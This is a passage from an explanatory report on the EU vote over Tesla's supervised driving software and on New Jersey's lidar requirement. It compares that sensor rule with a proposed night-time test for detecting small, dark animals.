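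Lithuania did so first, followed by Estonia, according to *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group. By late November, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, the Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia, Finland and Italy had joined them, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). With the Netherlands, that makes 12 of the 27 member states.

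Approval for the whole EU needs a vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, where each member state is represented. At least 55 percent of the states, or 15, must vote in favour, and together they must have at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

Two days after Musk's post about grey kittens, Popa linked it to the European vote, which Popa dated to 6 October. No vote took place that day. Loupia's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (2026) had reported on 25 September that the committee would only continue its discussion, for 25 minutes, and could not vote before December. The committee later moved its December meeting from the 1st to the 15th. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a vote on the 15th as possible but not certain.

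Prior's headline that Tesla is three votes short covers only the first condition, the number of countries. The 12 countries have about 29 percent of the EU's population, so adding three small ones would not meet the population condition. Adding Germany, Spain and Poland would bring the total to 15 countries and about 66 percent of the population. A country that has recognised the Dutch approval would probably vote for the same approval across the EU, but it does not have to.

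Germany's transport minister backed fast EU approval of Tesla's software in early October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). Germany had objected to the name "Full Self-Driving", and Tesla has since renamed the software Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. France and Sweden have withheld support because the software can exceed speed limits. Tesla agreed in September to a 10 percent margin over the limit, but the Belgian campaign group Johanna.be recorded cars going as much as 50 percent over. Nordic officials also had doubts about the software on icy roads, according to EVMagz, although Denmark and Finland later recognised the approval.

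None of these reported objections concerns darkness, small animals or low contrast. The closest is in a letter ETSC wrote for national ministers. In it, ETSC asks why they should adopt software that US authorities are investigating, partly over its failure to warn drivers, a reference to NHTSA's case about poor visibility. The committee meets in private, which ETSC criticised in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), so officials may have discussed night driving without anyone reporting it.

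A vote for Tesla would show that regulators accept cameras combined with an attentive human driver, but it would not settle whether cameras are enough for a robotaxi. RDW states that a car with the software "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* finds the software at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems and attributes this to strict monitoring of the driver. A rejection over speed limits would not be evidence against cameras.

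### Requiring sensors or requiring results

The main advantage of a hardware rule is that an inspector can check for a lidar in a few minutes, whereas judging how well a car drives takes many tests or many miles. The weakness of the 50,000-mile condition shows why a legislator might want such a rule. But an inspector who finds a lidar still doesn't know whether the software uses it well. To enforce New Jersey's rule fully, the inspector would also have to disable the cameras and see whether the car still avoided obstacles as it stopped.

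A hardware rule would also keep excluding camera-only cars even if they became as good at night as cars with lidar. New Jersey's bill limits this problem because it would expire when the state reports on the three-year pilot, no later than six months after the pilot ends.

Tesla asks New Jersey for a "technology-neutral" law based on outcomes. In principle this is the better rule, because a company could meet it with lidar, better cameras or lower speeds. But such a rule also needs evidence that outsiders can check, and Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep the company's low-visibility measurements confidential. The Dutch approval has a similar weakness. A regulator judged the whole system, but ETSC argues that no public evidence supports the safety claim.

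The table compares New Jersey's sensor rule with a hypothetical night test in which the car must not hit a small, dark target.

| Car | New Jersey's sensor rule | Night test |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only, detects the target too late | Fails | Fails |
| Cameras only, slows down on dim streets and stops in time | Fails | Passes |
| Cameras, lidar and radar, but the software ignores small objects | Probably passes | Fails |
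| Cameras, lidar and radar, detects the target and stops | Passes | Passes |

The two rules give different results for the cars in the middle rows. Legislators who think the third car is more likely than the second should prefer the test, unless no good test exists.

### What a night test would measure

A useful test would place a soft target 15 centimetres tall, either still or moving, in the car's lane on a track lit like a dim side street. Testers would measure the target's contrast with the road from the car's position, because headlights and street lamps change that contrast. They would record the car's distance from the target when it first responded and whether it stopped. Some runs would have no target, so that a car could not pass by braking for every dark patch.

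The target must be fair to every kind of sensor. A cold foam cat would put a thermal camera at a disadvantage, and a shiny one might reflect more of a lidar's light than fur does. Testers would also have to vary the target's shape and posture, or companies could train their software to recognise one particular dummy.

Official and consumer tests already do something similar with pedestrians. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that requires new cars to brake automatically for an adult dummy in the dark, and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The rule's test with a child dummy, which runs out from behind parked cars, is done only in daylight. Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme, has tested braking for pedestrians at night since 2018, and IIHS began night tests in 2022. None of the three appears to use an animal.

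A car could pass these tests and still miss a kitten. An adult 1.8 metres tall and half a metre wide covers about 40 times as much of the picture as the kitten in the earlier calculation. At 25 metres, with the same contrast and light, the signal-to-noise ratio would be 14.5 for the adult, about six times the kitten's 2.3.

But even a large target can be hard to detect. In IIHS tests published in 2025, two of three cars usually hit a dummy wearing reflective strips at night, although the strips help human drivers see people. A regulator that tested only one kind of clothing would have missed this.

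The test also needs many runs, because a car that stops in 20 runs out of 20 could still have a true failure rate of up to 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 runs without a failure. At five minutes each, those runs would take 25 hours of track time, or three or four nights, while 50 robotaxis working until 11 p.m. would need years to meet 300 such animals on the road.
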